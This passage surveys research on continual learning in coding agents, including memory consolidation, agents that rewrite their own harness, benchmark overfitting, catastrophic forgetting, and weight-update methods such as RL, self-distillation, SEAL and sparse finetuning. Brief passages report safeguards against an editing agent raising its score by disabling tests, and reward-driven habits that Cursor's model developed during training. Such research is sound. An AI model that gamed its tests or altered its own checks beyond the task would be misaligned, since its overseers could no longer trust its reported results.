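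The result held when the agent kept learning under each policy. Over 27 further runs with the families in random order, separate skills scored 0.063 higher than one shared skill and 0.055 higher than no updates. The agents gained 63 skills in total, a little over two per run, so most of the nine families still used the initial skill. Separate skills scored only 0.026 higher than a memory of the same size that retrieved the skill with the most similar wording. The harness had a label for each task's family, but bug reports have no such labels, and a real agent that misjudged the family would load the wrong rule.

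### What a coding agent carries from level to level

The later agents in Wu and colleagues' study had to divide up their memory without labels. They played ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games in which the player gets a grid of coloured cells and no instructions. Each game has several levels, and a strategy that wins one can fail on the next. The harness logs every move, while the agent keeps its knowledge in a directory of Python scripts and text notes. Wu and colleagues traced 4,786 scripts across 689 level changes in seven runs with three models.

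The agents wrote 2,319 scripts before a change of level. They did not use 74% of these again, and they rewrote 523 for a later level. The rewritten versions tended to keep the rules of the game and drop the details of the old level. In one game, the agent kept five functions of a simulator unchanged and replaced four, including those for the pieces on the board and the winning condition.

The agents only added to their notes. In one game, the agent described the player as two cells wide, then "corrected" this to one cell, and 80 actions later went back to two. All three claims stayed in the file, and none was marked as withdrawn. The agents organised their notes by level or by turn and left the contradictions in place. This was workable because they could consult the log, which they could not alter.

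The worst errors came from values that were right on one level and wrong on the next. In the game m0r0, the direction of a control flips on level 5 and flips back on level 6. All three runs with Claude Opus 5 used the level 4 direction on level 5 and failed at first. Two of them then rewrote the script to take the direction as an input, tried both values on level 6 and found the right one within a few actions. The third only changed the stored value, so the value was wrong again on level 6.

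The same fix would work for many coding notes. For example, "The test database is on port 5433" becomes wrong if the port changes, so the note could instead say "Read the test database's port from the settings file." However, the agents made this fix only in their scripts, and in their notes they still recorded the direction for each level as a fact.

The run in which the agent had to correct the direction twice still cleared all 183 levels and had the highest score of the seven. An outdated belief does little harm when the next few moves reveal the error, but in a software project the consequences of a wrong note may not appear for weeks. The study had no runs without memory, so it shows what the agents did with their files but not how much the files helped.

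### Correcting notes against the log

The prose agent above had no such safeguard, since rules written as prose can't be run against a log. Prose notes can be corrected between sessions through consolidation, in which the model rereads the logs and rewrites the memory files. Anthropic calls this "dreaming" and also offers it in a product. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) explains that notes written during a session may be wrong from the start or go out of date, and can then cause the same failure repeatedly.

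In Anthropic's example from *Pokémon Red*, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building near a cave called Mt. Moon, according to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026). Because it relied on this note, it misjudged its position and kept returning to a route it had already covered. During consolidation, Claude compared its notes with the original record of the session, then found and corrected the mistake. It then got through the cave and reached the next city, which the version with the false notes never did.

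This one case shows that a model can find and fix a false note without help from a person, and it gives a plausible explanation of how the note had trapped the agent. It doesn't show how often consolidation finds or introduces errors. The same pass may have improved other notes too, and the agent may have been lucky after the correction. A better test would start many copies of the agent from the same point in the game, some with the false note, some with the corrected one and some with no note about the building. If the copies with no note did as well as those with the corrected one, deleting the false note would have been enough.

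Other experiments show that rewriting notes can do damage. In *Useful memories become faulty*, Zhang gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to abstract puzzles and had it repeatedly condense them into lessons. Using those lessons, the model failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved with no memory. An agent that only kept or deleted the original records did at least as well as every consolidation method in the study. In *StaleBench* (2026), a model decided whether to keep, rewrite or delete stored facts whenever a related statement arrived. It deleted true facts about unrelated people or things, and searches no longer returned any version of 13% of the facts.

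Overwriting can also erase useful evidence of failure. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that add to their memory with agents that overwrite it. After the environment rejected an action, the overwriting agents repeated it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the agents that only added. So although append-only storage did badly after a reversal, it is valuable as a record of what happened. The agents in ARC-AGI-3 could safely discard beliefs because the harness kept the evidence.

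Even a complete log can't always show whether a note is correct. The building in *Pokémon Red* doesn't move, so an old record of its location remains good evidence, but a log from before a team changed its deployment branch would support the outdated note. The level 4 log in m0r0 couldn't have exposed the wrong direction, because that direction was right on level 4. If a test failed once and then passed, the log is consistent with both a random failure and a fault that appears only when the tests run in a certain order.

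In such cases the agent has to check the current state of the project or run a new experiment, such as repeating the test in both orders. If it can't do either, it can record the claim as a guess, along with what it saw and when. A later session can still settle the question, provided that the agent doesn't rewrite the guess as a fact the next time it tidies its notes.

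## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools

Since 2025, several research groups have let agents edit their own harness, the program that runs the model. The agents edit its standing instructions, its tools and the code that decides when a job is finished, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because the harness runs the model, the model can't ignore a wrong rule in the harness's code the way it can ignore a wrong note.

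A better harness can raise a model's score a lot. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) report that the scores listed for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. They could not reproduce the ForgeCode score.

### How an agent edits its own harness

Most of these systems repeat the same loop. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the harness saves a trace of every command, output and message in each run. A separate model session, often called the proposer, reads the traces and scores, looks for failures that a better harness would have prevented, and edits the harness. The agent then attempts tasks with the new version. The loop keeps the edit if the score rises, and otherwise usually goes back to the old version.

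Suppose many attempts failed because the agent ran a project's tests before compiling its C package. The proposer could add advice to the instructions, write a build tool for the model to call, or add a check that prevents any job from ending until the tests have passed. The check would also affect jobs where the user only wanted an explanation of the code.

Fixing a bug in the project improves the program but doesn't change the agent. Zhou and colleagues classify AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, as improving programs rather than the agent. The two are easy to confuse here because a harness is itself a program, and editing it is an ordinary coding task. If the agent moves to a different project, a better search tool will still help it, but the bug fix won't.

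### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 theoretical design for a self-improving program, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove this for changes to a practical coding agent. For example, a tool for running tests may help the agent in one project and hinder it in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a benchmark to evaluate changes instead of requiring a proof.

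The system starts with one simple agent that has a shell and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its benchmark runs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This matters because a weaker version may lead to a better one, and the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their own parents.

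The first agent solved 20.0% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects, and the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added to themselves a more precise editing tool and a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best.

When the original agent did all the editing, progress levelled off early, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents. Progress was also worse without the archive, because each bad edit became the starting point for the next edit. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists two later related systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools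 while working on a task.

### AHE and Meta-Harness

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE; Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts more effort into diagnosis. The starting harness has only a shell, so that any other component would be included only if it helped. In each round, GPT-5.4 attempts all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice. A second agent on the same model reads the traces and reports why each task succeeded or failed. A third edits the harness, which consists of seven kinds of files, including instructions, tools, long-term memory and "middleware" (code that runs between the model's steps).

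With every edit, the third agent has to list the tasks it expects to fix and those it might break. After the next round, the loop compares the list with the results and reverts edits that didn't work. The agent has no write access to the tests or the model settings, so it can't raise the score by disabling the tests or switching to a stronger model.

After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the score had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex. Lin and colleagues then added each new component to the starting harness on its own. The memory, which held 12 lessons, raised the score to 75.3%, while the tools raised it to 73.0% and the middleware to 71.9%. The new instructions lowered it to 67.4%. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Several components made the agent recheck its work, so together they used up steps on redundant checks.

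Judging by its lists of predictions, the editing agent only partly understood its own changes. About 34% of the tasks it expected to fix started to pass, five times the rate for random guesses. But it foresaw only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, compared with 5% for random guesses.

Meta-Harness, the system of Lee and colleagues, saves the code, scores and traces of every earlier harness in a folder. The proposer, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, searches this folder with ordinary commands instead of relying on a separate agent to write reports. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round. In a text classification task, summaries were a poor substitute for the raw traces. The median harness scored 50.0% when the proposer could read the traces, 34.9% when it got only scores and summaries, and 34.6% when it got only scores.

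On Terminal-Bench 2, Meta-Harness reached 76.4% with Opus 4.6. Its search started from two human-written harnesses, the better of which scored 74.7%. The difference is one or two tasks out of 89.

### Scores on the tasks used for tuning

AHE and Meta-Harness tuned their harnesses on the same 89 tasks used for the final score. Lee and colleagues say this is standard practice on Terminal-Bench, which they consider too small to split into tuning and test sets. They also checked their harnesses for text copied from particular tasks.

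This practice inflates the score even if nobody copies anything. AHE reports the best harness from its ten rounds. If ten harnesses were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 3 points above the true level on average. The proposer may also make edits that help only on these tasks.

The table compares gains, in percentage points, on the tuning tasks with gains on tasks the loop never used. The second and third rows come from *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tuned on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for the final test.

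| System | Gain on tuning tasks | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AHE, tuned on Terminal-Bench 2 | 7.3 | 0.4 (SWE-bench Verified) |
| AHE, tuned on 50 SWE-bench tasks | 9.0 | 3.1 (the other 450) |
| HarnessCompass, tuned on the same 50 | 12.0 | 8.8 (the other 450) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, tuned on SWE-bench | 30.0 | 14.7 (Polyglot) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, tuned on Polyglot | 24.0 | 4.5 (SWE-bench) |

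All the gains shrink, though none disappears. AHE's 0.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is two tasks out of 500. But the harness used 12% fewer tokens there than the starting version, so it may have made the agent more efficient without making it more capable.

HarnessCompass did better on the 450 tasks not used for tuning largely because it rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or function, or that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. This restriction alone raised the score on those tasks from 51.6% to 58.4%, compared with 54.7% for AHE. The researchers next let the agent's own complaints about the harness guide the edits. This raised the score on the 50 tuning tasks from 62.0% to 66.0% but lowered it on the other 450 to 55.8%. The final version tests changes to guidance and to code separately before merging them, which brought the score on the 450 tasks to 60.4%.

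*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result. It divided a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2 into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. AHE's average score across three models on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% both before and after tuning. A test this small could miss a gain of a few points, and Wang and colleagues suspect that a shell and a short prompt are already enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. By contrast, *Raven* (2026) describes a method called HarnessBank that improved the scores of the small model Qwen3.6-27B on unseen tasks from seven benchmarks.

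### Gains from extra attempts

A loop that runs for many rounds also gives the agent many attempts at every task. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts, even if it learns nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore compared AHE with simpler ways of using five attempts per task. In the last column, the agents could use the test results, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The figures are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

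| Method | Score without test results | Solved at least once, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revising the solution after each attempt | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Revising one harness for all tasks (AHE) | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

AHE did worse than plain repetition in both columns. Its revised harness scored 69.7% on a single attempt, so only about 2 of the 11 points between 67.6% and 79.0% can be due to a better harness. This test had fewer rounds than the original AHE experiment, and Wang and colleagues switched off a helper that looks for useful skills in public coding agents, because it could bring in solutions that people had already fitted to the benchmark. If that helper contributed to the original 7.3-point gain, part of that gain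 did not come from the agent's experience.

Repeated attempts are a good control, but they are no substitute for learning. Nothing carries over to the next task, so the agent needs five attempts again and some way to recognise the best one. A better harness only has to be built once and then helps on every task. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines the two, since one of the features its agents wrote was a routine for making several attempts. That routine is a lasting change to the agent, but part of the higher score comes from the extra computation it uses on every task.

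In unfamiliar games, agents scored much higher when they could edit their harness than when they could only try again. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 up to 2,000 actions in each of the 25 ARC-AGI-3 games. It scored 43.3 out of 100 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could edit its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra raised its score from 11.8 to 100 by editing its harness.

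Saved tools probably explain much of this. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that scored 20.5% on the same games, while the open harness Hermes scored 8.3% with the same model. About 62% of the agent's actions came from routines it had saved earlier in the game. Hermes used 86% of its tool calls to run code but almost never saved any of it, so it kept rewriting the same map readers and path finders. The two harnesses also differed in other ways, and each played every game only once.

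These tools helped on later levels of the game in which the agent wrote them. Neither experiment tested them in a different game, so the results are evidence of learning within one long task but don't show whether the agent would do better on a new one.

### What carries over to other models

AHE's harness, tuned with GPT-5.4, raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points. However, Lin and colleagues measured this on the same 89 tasks used for tuning, so edits that suited those tasks could have helped every model.

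Other experiments tested harnesses on both new models and new tasks. The final HarnessCompass version, also tuned with GPT-5.4, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.2% to 73.6% on the 450 unseen tasks. Lee and colleagues used one small model to develop a harness that retrieves solved mathematics problems as examples. On 200 new problems, this harness raised the average score of that model and four others from 34.1% to 38.8%. These gains are modest, but they are hard to explain by repeated attempts or familiar tasks.

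*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) examines what such gains consist of. The same model solves tasks in a harness and then edits that harness, which starts at 49 lines. Each of five rounds uses 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, and the final test uses only unseen tasks. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained about 5 points, which brought them level with their scores in Claude Code and Codex.

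For GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the gain came from runs that had crashed or timed out. The starting harness passed every command's full output to the model, so one broad search could exceed the input limit and end the run. All four models in the study fixed this in the first round by truncating long outputs. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of searches through a large collection of documents, the fix raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 34% to 90%, although the benchmark was not used for tuning. On four other benchmarks not used for tuning, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

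Cutting long outputs is useful everywhere, but engineers had already built it into commercial harnesses. An agent that starts from 49 lines can gain a lot by rediscovering such basics, but it would have less to find if it started from Codex or Claude Code.

Self-editing can also make an agent worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker of the two OpenAI models, ended 9.2 points below its starting score. In the first round it added a form of compaction that could delete almost everything, including the user's later requests, except the original task. The agent then repeated work it no longer had a record of. Luna wrongly attributed the repetition to too much history, and over the next three rounds it reduced the history kept by the harness from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. Xu's loop accepts any new version that runs, without comparing scores, so it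 did not reject the harmful changes.

### Forgetting with fixed weights

All of these loops tune a harness on one fixed mixture of tasks, but a developer may ask an agent to fix bugs one month and write tests the next. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2026) tested what happens when the type of task changes. The tasks were 50 bug fixes from SWE-benchVerified, 50 SWT-Bench tasks that involve writing tests to expose a bug, and 30 FeatureBench tasks that involve adding a feature to an existing project. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a harness that started at about 100 lines.

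Zhao and colleagues first ran AHE for nine rounds and Meta-Harness for five on each type of task separately. Scores on bug fixing rose from 82% to 96% with AHE and 94% with Meta-Harness. Scores on test writing rose from 82% to 100% with both, and scores on feature building rose by more than 10 points. These figures apparently come from the same tasks used for tuning, so they probably overstate the improvement.

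They then took the best harness for each type of task, tuned it on another type for five more rounds, and retested it on the first type. They did this for all six ordered pairs of task types. The table shows five of the results. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published relative losses.

| First task type | Second task type | Method | First task before | First task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
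| Bug fixing | Feature building | AHE | 96% | about 68% |
| Bug fixing | Feature building | Meta-Harness | 94% | 32% |
| Bug fixing | Test writing | AHE | 96% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | Test writing | Meta-Harness | 94% | about 2% |
| Test writing | Feature building | Meta-Harness | 100% | 62% |

The agents lost more than they had gained. Even the untuned harness fixed 82% of the bugs, so an inflated starting score can't explain a fall to 32% or to zero. Machine learning researchers call such a loss catastrophic forgetting and usually study it in networks whose weights change during training, but here the weights stayed the same.

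To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues compared the harnesses' code and examined 520 traces. They attributed 87.1% of the changes from pass to fail to verification rules, which control what the agent has to check or submit. Changes to the order of work accounted for 8.2%, and limits on time or steps for 0.6%. The rest fitted none of these types.

They then added one example of each type to the best bug-fixing harness.

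| Change to the harness | Bugs fixed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 246 seconds |
| Verification rule learned from test writing | 0% | 416 seconds |
| Order of work learned from feature building | 66% | 822 seconds |
| Time limits learned from feature building | 96% | 440 seconds |

The verification rule rejected any submission that changed files other than tests. This is sensible for test-writing tasks, but fixing a bug requires changing the source code, so the harness rejected every correct bug fix. The second change made the agent explore the project at length before editing and blocked commands such as pip and git that fetch outside resources.

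With the same weights but without the rule, the model fixed 96% of the bugs, so it had not lost the ability to fix them. The rule's effect would look like forgetting to a user, but a developer could undo it by deleting the rule.

Neither loop included the old tasks in its second stage, so nothing in that stage favored keeping the earlier skill. Xu tried to prevent this loss by mixing in old tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved on to a new benchmark, each round combined 40 new tasks with 20 old ones that the model had already solved. Its average score on the five original benchmarks fell by only 2.7 points, but its score on one of them, GAIA2, fell from 47% to 38%. A newly added rule had made one category of GAIA2 task impossible to complete, and none of the 20 old tasks happened to come from that category.

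Repeating old tasks therefore protects only the kinds of work in the sample. AHE was poor at predicting what its edits would break, which suggests that the editing agent's own judgment won't protect the other kinds.

Another option is to keep both rules and apply each to the right kind of task. In an earlier version of the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Meta-Harness did this by itself, writing a condition that required source code for bug fixes and test files for test writing. But the condition identified test-writing tasks by a sentence pattern that all the SWT-Bench prompts shared. When the researchers reworded the prompts to remove the pattern, such conditions no longer appeared. In real use, a harness with separate rules, like the separate repair skills that Cheng and colleagues tested, would have to infer the type of task from an ordinary message.

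## Experiments on putting new knowledge into the weights

Notes and harness edits do not change the model's weights. In March 2026, Cursor published a detailed account of how it changed an existing model's weights to make its coding model Composer 2.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor started from an open model trained by another company. It chose Kimi K2.5 over GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 based on speed and on tests of how well each model could predict Cursor's own code, answer questions about software libraries, and work out the contents of a file after many edits. Cursor based the library questions on facts that earlier Composer models had needed to finish a job but had to find by reading a library's source code or searching the web.

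Cursor then continued the model's pretraining on a large collection of text, most of it code, and the model got steadily better at predicting Cursor's own codebase. To test whether better prediction makes a better agent, Cursor trained copies of a smaller model for three different lengths of time, then gave them all the same supervised examples and the same amount of reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better ended with higher rewards.

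Cursor trained Composer 2 with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks, followed by reinforcement learning. If four attempts at fixing a bug earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the algorithm subtracts the average of 0.5 from each, so the successful attempts count as +0.5 in the update and the failures as −0.5. Some versions of the algorithm also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Cursor omits this step because, when every attempt is correct, it would turn a trivial difference in behaviour into a large update.

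During training, Cursor's model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Rewarding correct code did not prevent this, so Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

Cursor evaluated checkpoints in a fixed copy of its own product. Its main benchmark, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its engineers' sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public bug-fixing benchmarks. Cursor also tested how the model handles interruptions and whether it leaves the code alone when the user only asks a question. The table shows scores in Cursor's harness.

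| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the starting model | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5, the previous version | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench, the test closest to its training tasks. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual depends on the harness, since the developer of Kimi K2.5 reports a score of 73.0 for that model, almost the same as Composer 2's. All three benchmarks measure coding, so they don't test whether the model got worse at anything else.

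This kind of training produces lasting learning, but Cursor chose what the model practised. What a customer discovered about a private repository would not enter the weights unless the model's developer trained on users' sessions, as some companies do.

### Why new training can damage old skills

A model uses largely the same weights for every task, so a training step that lowers the loss on new data can raise it on old data. A harness, by contrast, can use a condition to limit a rule to one kind of task.

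Suppose a toy model has two weights, both equal to 1, and computes w₁a + w₂b from the inputs a and b. Its old skill is to output 2 for the input (1, 1). The developer now wants it to output 3 for the input (1, 0), where it outputs 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1, one gradient step on the new example raises w₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because b is zero. The new answer is now right, but the model outputs 4 instead of 2 for the old input. The weights 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, but training on the new example alone doesn't change w₂.

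For a small training step, the change in the old loss is approximately

ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

The loss on the old data rises when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions and falls when they point in broadly similar directions. If the model already fits the old data perfectly, as in the toy example, the old gradient is zero and any change to its outputs on that data makes them worse.

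Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, review the standard remedies for such forgetting.

| Remedy | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The developer mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data | The more a model has learned, the more it has to rehearse |
| Small added weight sets | The developer freezes the old weights and trains a few new ones | The new weights have little room for knowledge |
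| Limits on drift | The loss includes a penalty for moving far from the old outputs, or for changing weights that matter to old tasks | The penalty can also slow down new learning |

In the toy example, replay would solve the problem. Alternating between the two examples during training, with small enough steps, would bring the weights to 3 and −1.

The most common way to add weights to a model is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. A 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix has about 4.2 million entries, while two thin matrices with 2,048 × 32 entries each have 131,072 in total, or about 3% as many. LoRA does not prevent forgetting, because the added matrices also change the model's outputs on old tasks, but a developer can remove them to restore the original model.

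### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

How much a model forgets also depends on how it learns the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a simple reward for success. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They measured forgetting on six older benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

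Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on earlier tasks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp drops on other tasks.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from that of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

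KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model assigns to output y, and π(y) is the new model's. For the agent that went from compiling first 20% of the time to 70%, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. Across the language models, a curve based on the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

In a small image-recognition experiment, the same kind of curve explained 96%. The network was shown a handwritten digit, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, and any odd digit for an odd one. Supervised training pushed the network towards one arbitrary set of correct answers, while reinforcement learning let it keep the correct answers it already tended to give. When the researchers chose the supervised answers closest to the network's existing behaviour, the network forgot even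 less than it did with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from staying close to the original model.

Programming resembles this digit task because many programs can pass the same tests. A model trained on a supervised example learns one fix, including its layout and variable names, but it can pass a test with any working fix it would naturally write.

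Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. If a job depends on an internal command that the model has never seen, every attempt may fail, leaving no success to reinforce.

### Turning the effect of a context into a weight change

Dherin and colleagues needed a separate computation to turn the effect of a context into a lasting "thought patch" in a toy model. Self-distillation does something similar in full-sized language models. In the version from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), one model acts as both "teacher" and "student". The teacher sees a task and an expert's solution, while the student sees only the task and writes an answer. For each token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

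Suppose the student runs the tests first 80% of the time, while the teacher, whose context includes an expert's solution that compiles the C package, does so only 30% of the time. Training lowers the student's rate towards 30%, and the student keeps the new habit when its context contains no expert's solution. The student learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but needs no reward.

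On a set of tool-use tasks, the model solved 42% alone and 100% with a suitable demonstration in its context. The demonstration also changed the model's behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning did. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 with the demonstration and 1.26 after fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues then taught a model with 7 billion weights tool use, chemistry and medical reasoning, one after another. The model kept each skill as it learned the next when they used self-distillation, but each skill declined once training moved on when they used ordinary supervised training.

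Supervised training on short medical answers also shortened the reasoning of a model that normally reasons at length before answering, and reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation on the same answers raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns in context. In the chemistry experiment, it did worse than supervised training on the model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points on the 7-billion version and by seven on the 14-billion version. In-context learning may therefore be something training can build on, not just a weaker substitute for it.

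The method uses about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and still causes some forgetting. The student can also learn to use phrases such as "Based on the text" when it has been given no text. The method requires correct demonstrations, which most coding sessions don't provide. Coding agents do get plenty of feedback such as error messages, and *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant called SDPO that gives the teacher this feedback instead of demonstrations.

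### Models that write their own training data

A model can also write its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list, then tests the copy with questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the copy's answers improve, the system trains the model to write similar lists. Over many rounds, the model gets better at writing material that it can learn from.

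A model trained directly on a passage answered 33.5% of questions correctly, compared with 47.0% for SEAL, which trains the model on lessons it writes itself. Those lessons also worked better than ones written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

In a second test, on small visual puzzles, the model chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. After it had learned to make these choices, 72.5% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 20% before and none when it only saw the examples in its context. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a model of this size could solve them with suitable training.

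Google's "sleep" method builds on SEAL. Google Research publicised it in October 2026 in *The sleep framework*, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. One stage of the method is called "dreaming", as is Anthropic's consolidation of memory files, but Google's method changes the weights.

The model has blocks of weights that update at different speeds. A fast block may update ten times for every update of the next, slower block, and each update can overwrite what the fast block held before. So in the first half of sleep, before the fast block updates, the method adds a small set of weights to the slower block and trains only those, until the model with the new weights behaves like the model before the update. In the second half, called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently read, keeps the most promising pieces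 and a few random ones, and trains on them much as SEAL does.

The table compares the methods on questions about passages that the model can no longer see.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training without self-written material | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

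Most of the gain comes from the self-written material, since removing the dreaming stage lowers scores by 10 to 13 points. The full method scores only two or three points higher than SEAL. It looks stronger in a test where a model learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context lost most of what it had gained, while one with three stages of consolidation kept nearly all of it. The main experiments cover text, translation, mathematics and puzzles, but not coding.

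### Changing only a few weights

Since forgetting comes from sharing weights among tasks, another approach is to change only weights that other tasks rarely use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues replaced part of one layer in a model with 1.3 billion weights by a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model reads only a few dozen slots in each of four lookups. The method ranks the slots by

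score = (share of this batch's reads) × log((number of background batches + 1) / (background batches that use the slot + 1))

A batch is a small group of training texts. Suppose there are 1,000 background batches, sampled from ordinary text. One slot receives 1% of the reads for a new fact but appears in 900 background batches, so its score is 0.01 × log(1001/901), or about 0.001. A second slot receives 0.5% of the reads but appears in nine background batches, so its score is 0.005 × log(1001/10), or about 0.023. The second slot scores over 20 times higher, although the new fact uses it half as often. The method trains only the top-scoring slots (500 in the main test) and freezes everything else.

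The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on these fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method. The model learned at least as much with the sparse method as with the other two. A later paper, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), also found that sparse updates caused little forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged mathematical reasoning.

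Learning one fact at a time is close to what an agent would have to do after each session. Lin and colleagues point out that a single user's message is small and narrow as training data, which makes the model more likely to lose its general abilities. Their method is promising, but they tested it on a model about 800 times smaller than the one behind Composer 2, and it requires a model with memory slots.

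### Weights that change during a session

Some models update part of their weights while they read. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that continues to train on its context by predicting each next token, which compresses the text into its weights. Earlier training prepares the weights to improve under these updates. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the model stores what it reads in temporary "fast weights", which affect how it processes later tokens.

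*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) applies a similar idea to text that is about to leave the context. The model first goes over the text several times and refines its fast weights. More passes improved its reasoning about the removed text on artificial tasks and a mathematics benchmark.

These methods could reduce the losses that compaction causes in long sessions. But if the software discards the fast weights along with the context, the next session starts from the same checkpoint as before. Information saved in a text file can still be available in that session.

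### The same facts in the context and in the weights

In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues gave models the same new information either in the context or through fine-tuning. Models often generalised better from the context. After fine-tuning on a statement, they could fail to answer a question that reversed it or to draw a simple conclusion from it. A coding equivalent would be a model that trains on "The billing service calls the tax module" and then can't say what calls the tax module, though it could read the answer if the sentence were in its context.

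The disadvantage of training can be reduced. Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning results by adding to the training data conclusions that a model had drawn in context. Zweiger and colleagues note that such training can even outperform in-context learning.

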